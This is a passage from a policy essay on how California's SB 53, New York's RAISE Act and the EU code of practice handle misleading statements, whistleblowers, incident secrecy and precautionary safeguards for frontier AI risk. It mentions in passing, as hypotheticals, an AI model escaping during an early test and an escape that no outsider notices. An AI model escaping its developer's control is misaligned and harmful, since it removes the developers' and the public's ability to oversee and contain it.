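The chief executive's statement could be illegal in California, where SB 53 bans developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models. Because the ban covers misleading statements, it might apply to a true remark about uncertainty that hid what the company knew. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which protects honest sceptics. A chief executive who had read the scientists' report would find that exemption hard to use, but one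 who had deliberately avoided reading it might be able to.

The attorney general would still have to find out what the scientists had concluded. The answer might be in the company's summary of risks from internal use, but that goes to the emergency office, which must restrict it to staff with a specific need to know. The act expressly lets the office pass on incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but it doesn't mention these summaries. The only official who can sue over a misleading statement may therefore never see the best evidence that it was misleading. The RAISE Act contains almost the same ban, but it lets New York's new office share the summaries with other authorities and requires it to consider sending them to the attorney general.

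One of the scientists could also report the contradiction. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill, or disclosures to the press. An engineer in another department would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. "Illusion" is too strong, because the law protects the people most likely to write the damaging assessment.

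The European code would give officials the fullest private record. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk category than any they have built, and explain their assumptions and uncertainties. A company that told the public such models were decades away, while telling the AI Office to expect one in 18 months, would have contradicted itself in writing. But the code has no equivalent of the American bans on misleading the public, and the AI Office must keep commercial information confidential. The AI Act also exempts models that companies use only for research before release, so a company could argue that a model's escape during an early test is outside the rules.

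None of these rules would let the public compare the two statements, and none covers trade associations. The coal and oil companies spread much of their doubt through such groups, and an AI company could do the same through a lobby group or a super PAC.

Financial auditing offers a model for the missing check. An auditor reads a company's private books and publishes a short opinion on whether its public accounts are fair. Each year, an outside assessor with access to an AI company's test results and internal estimates could similarly publish one paragraph on whether the company's public claims about risk match its private ones, which would reveal no secrets. The assessor would need protection from the company paying for the assessment, a problem that financial auditing has never fully solved.

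### "We cannot rule it out"

Some companies have begun to treat uncertainty about a model's dangers as a reason for precautions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft of the model and its misuse for weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could give dangerous help with chemical or biological weapons, but unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out. Two months later OpenAI applied its safeguards for high biological risk to ChatGPT Agent, although it had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

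These decisions reverse Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol, under which the public carried the risk until someone proved harm. They also give companies a reason to test more. Suppose two companies each run 100 tests and neither company's model does anything dangerous. The first has promised safeguards only if a test finds a problem, so it adds none, and running fewer tests would make it even less likely to find one. The second has promised safeguards unless its tests exclude a failure rate above 1%. A hundred clean runs exclude only rates above about 3%, so it has to add safeguards or run about 300 clean tests in total.

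A company's statement that it "cannot rule out" a danger is much less useful without the threshold for ruling it out. No finite set of tests can rule out every danger, so the statement is true of almost any system, and a company that wants to look powerful can make it for effect. A company under commercial pressure can just as easily announce that it has ruled the danger out, by a standard it chose after seeing the results. Hostile readers could also treat "we cannot rule it out" as a confession that the model can build weapons, or as an admission that nobody has any evidence. For outsiders to check the decision, the company would have to publish the result that would have ruled the danger out, the tests it ran, and the safeguards it added.

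In August 2026 OpenAI said that its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fortune reports that the company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. Like OpenAI's delayed sale of shares, the pause could cost it money, though "some internal work" could mean most of the project or a small part of it.

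The European code has a weaker version of the same principle. Signatories recognise that they will often have to use the most advanced methods of managing a risk unless the risk can be "conclusively ruled out" with a simpler method. They also accept the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. No simpler method could meet the standard if "conclusively" were taken literally, so the AI Office will have to decide how much evidence is enough.

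### Secrets, costs and defensive reports

Companies can fairly keep some things private, since a rival could learn from details of how a company trained a model, and an attacker could learn from a list of the prompts that defeated its safeguards. But outsiders judging the risk mostly need to know how many tests the company ran, how many the model failed and how serious the failures were. SB 53 requires a company that blacks out part of a document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. The weakness is that the company first decides what to remove, and an official has to suspect something before asking to see the original.

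Secrecy about incidents is harder to defend, though not always wrong. California's legislators exempted incident reports from the state's public records law because publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response. That is a good reason to keep a report private while a security hole is open but not after the company has closed it, and the act sets no date after which a report becomes public.

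The strongest objection about cost is that each state may require its own forms. Both state laws partly address this by letting officials accept a federal incident-reporting standard instead of their own if it is at least as strict. Congress could therefore end most of the duplication by setting such a standard, without cancelling the state laws.

The most serious objection is that companies will report defensively. Under a ban on misleading statements, a company can be punished for what it says, so its safest course may be to say little. Where the law requires a report, lawyers may list every conceivable danger, as a16z predicted of SB 1047, and obscure the one that matters. The good-faith exemption should reduce both temptations, but a cautious lawyer won't rely on an exemption that no court has interpreted.

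Standard questions would reveal more, because a company can't answer "How many runs did you make, and how many failed?" with a list of hypothetical dangers. Regulators could also reduce the penalties for honest reporting. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system where American pilots report near-misses, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't punish pilots for unintentional mistakes they report promptly. An AI version could protect companies from fines over near-misses they report quickly, while leaving them liable for any harm they cause. It would have collected reports of the Hugging Face attack and of any escape that no outsider noticed.
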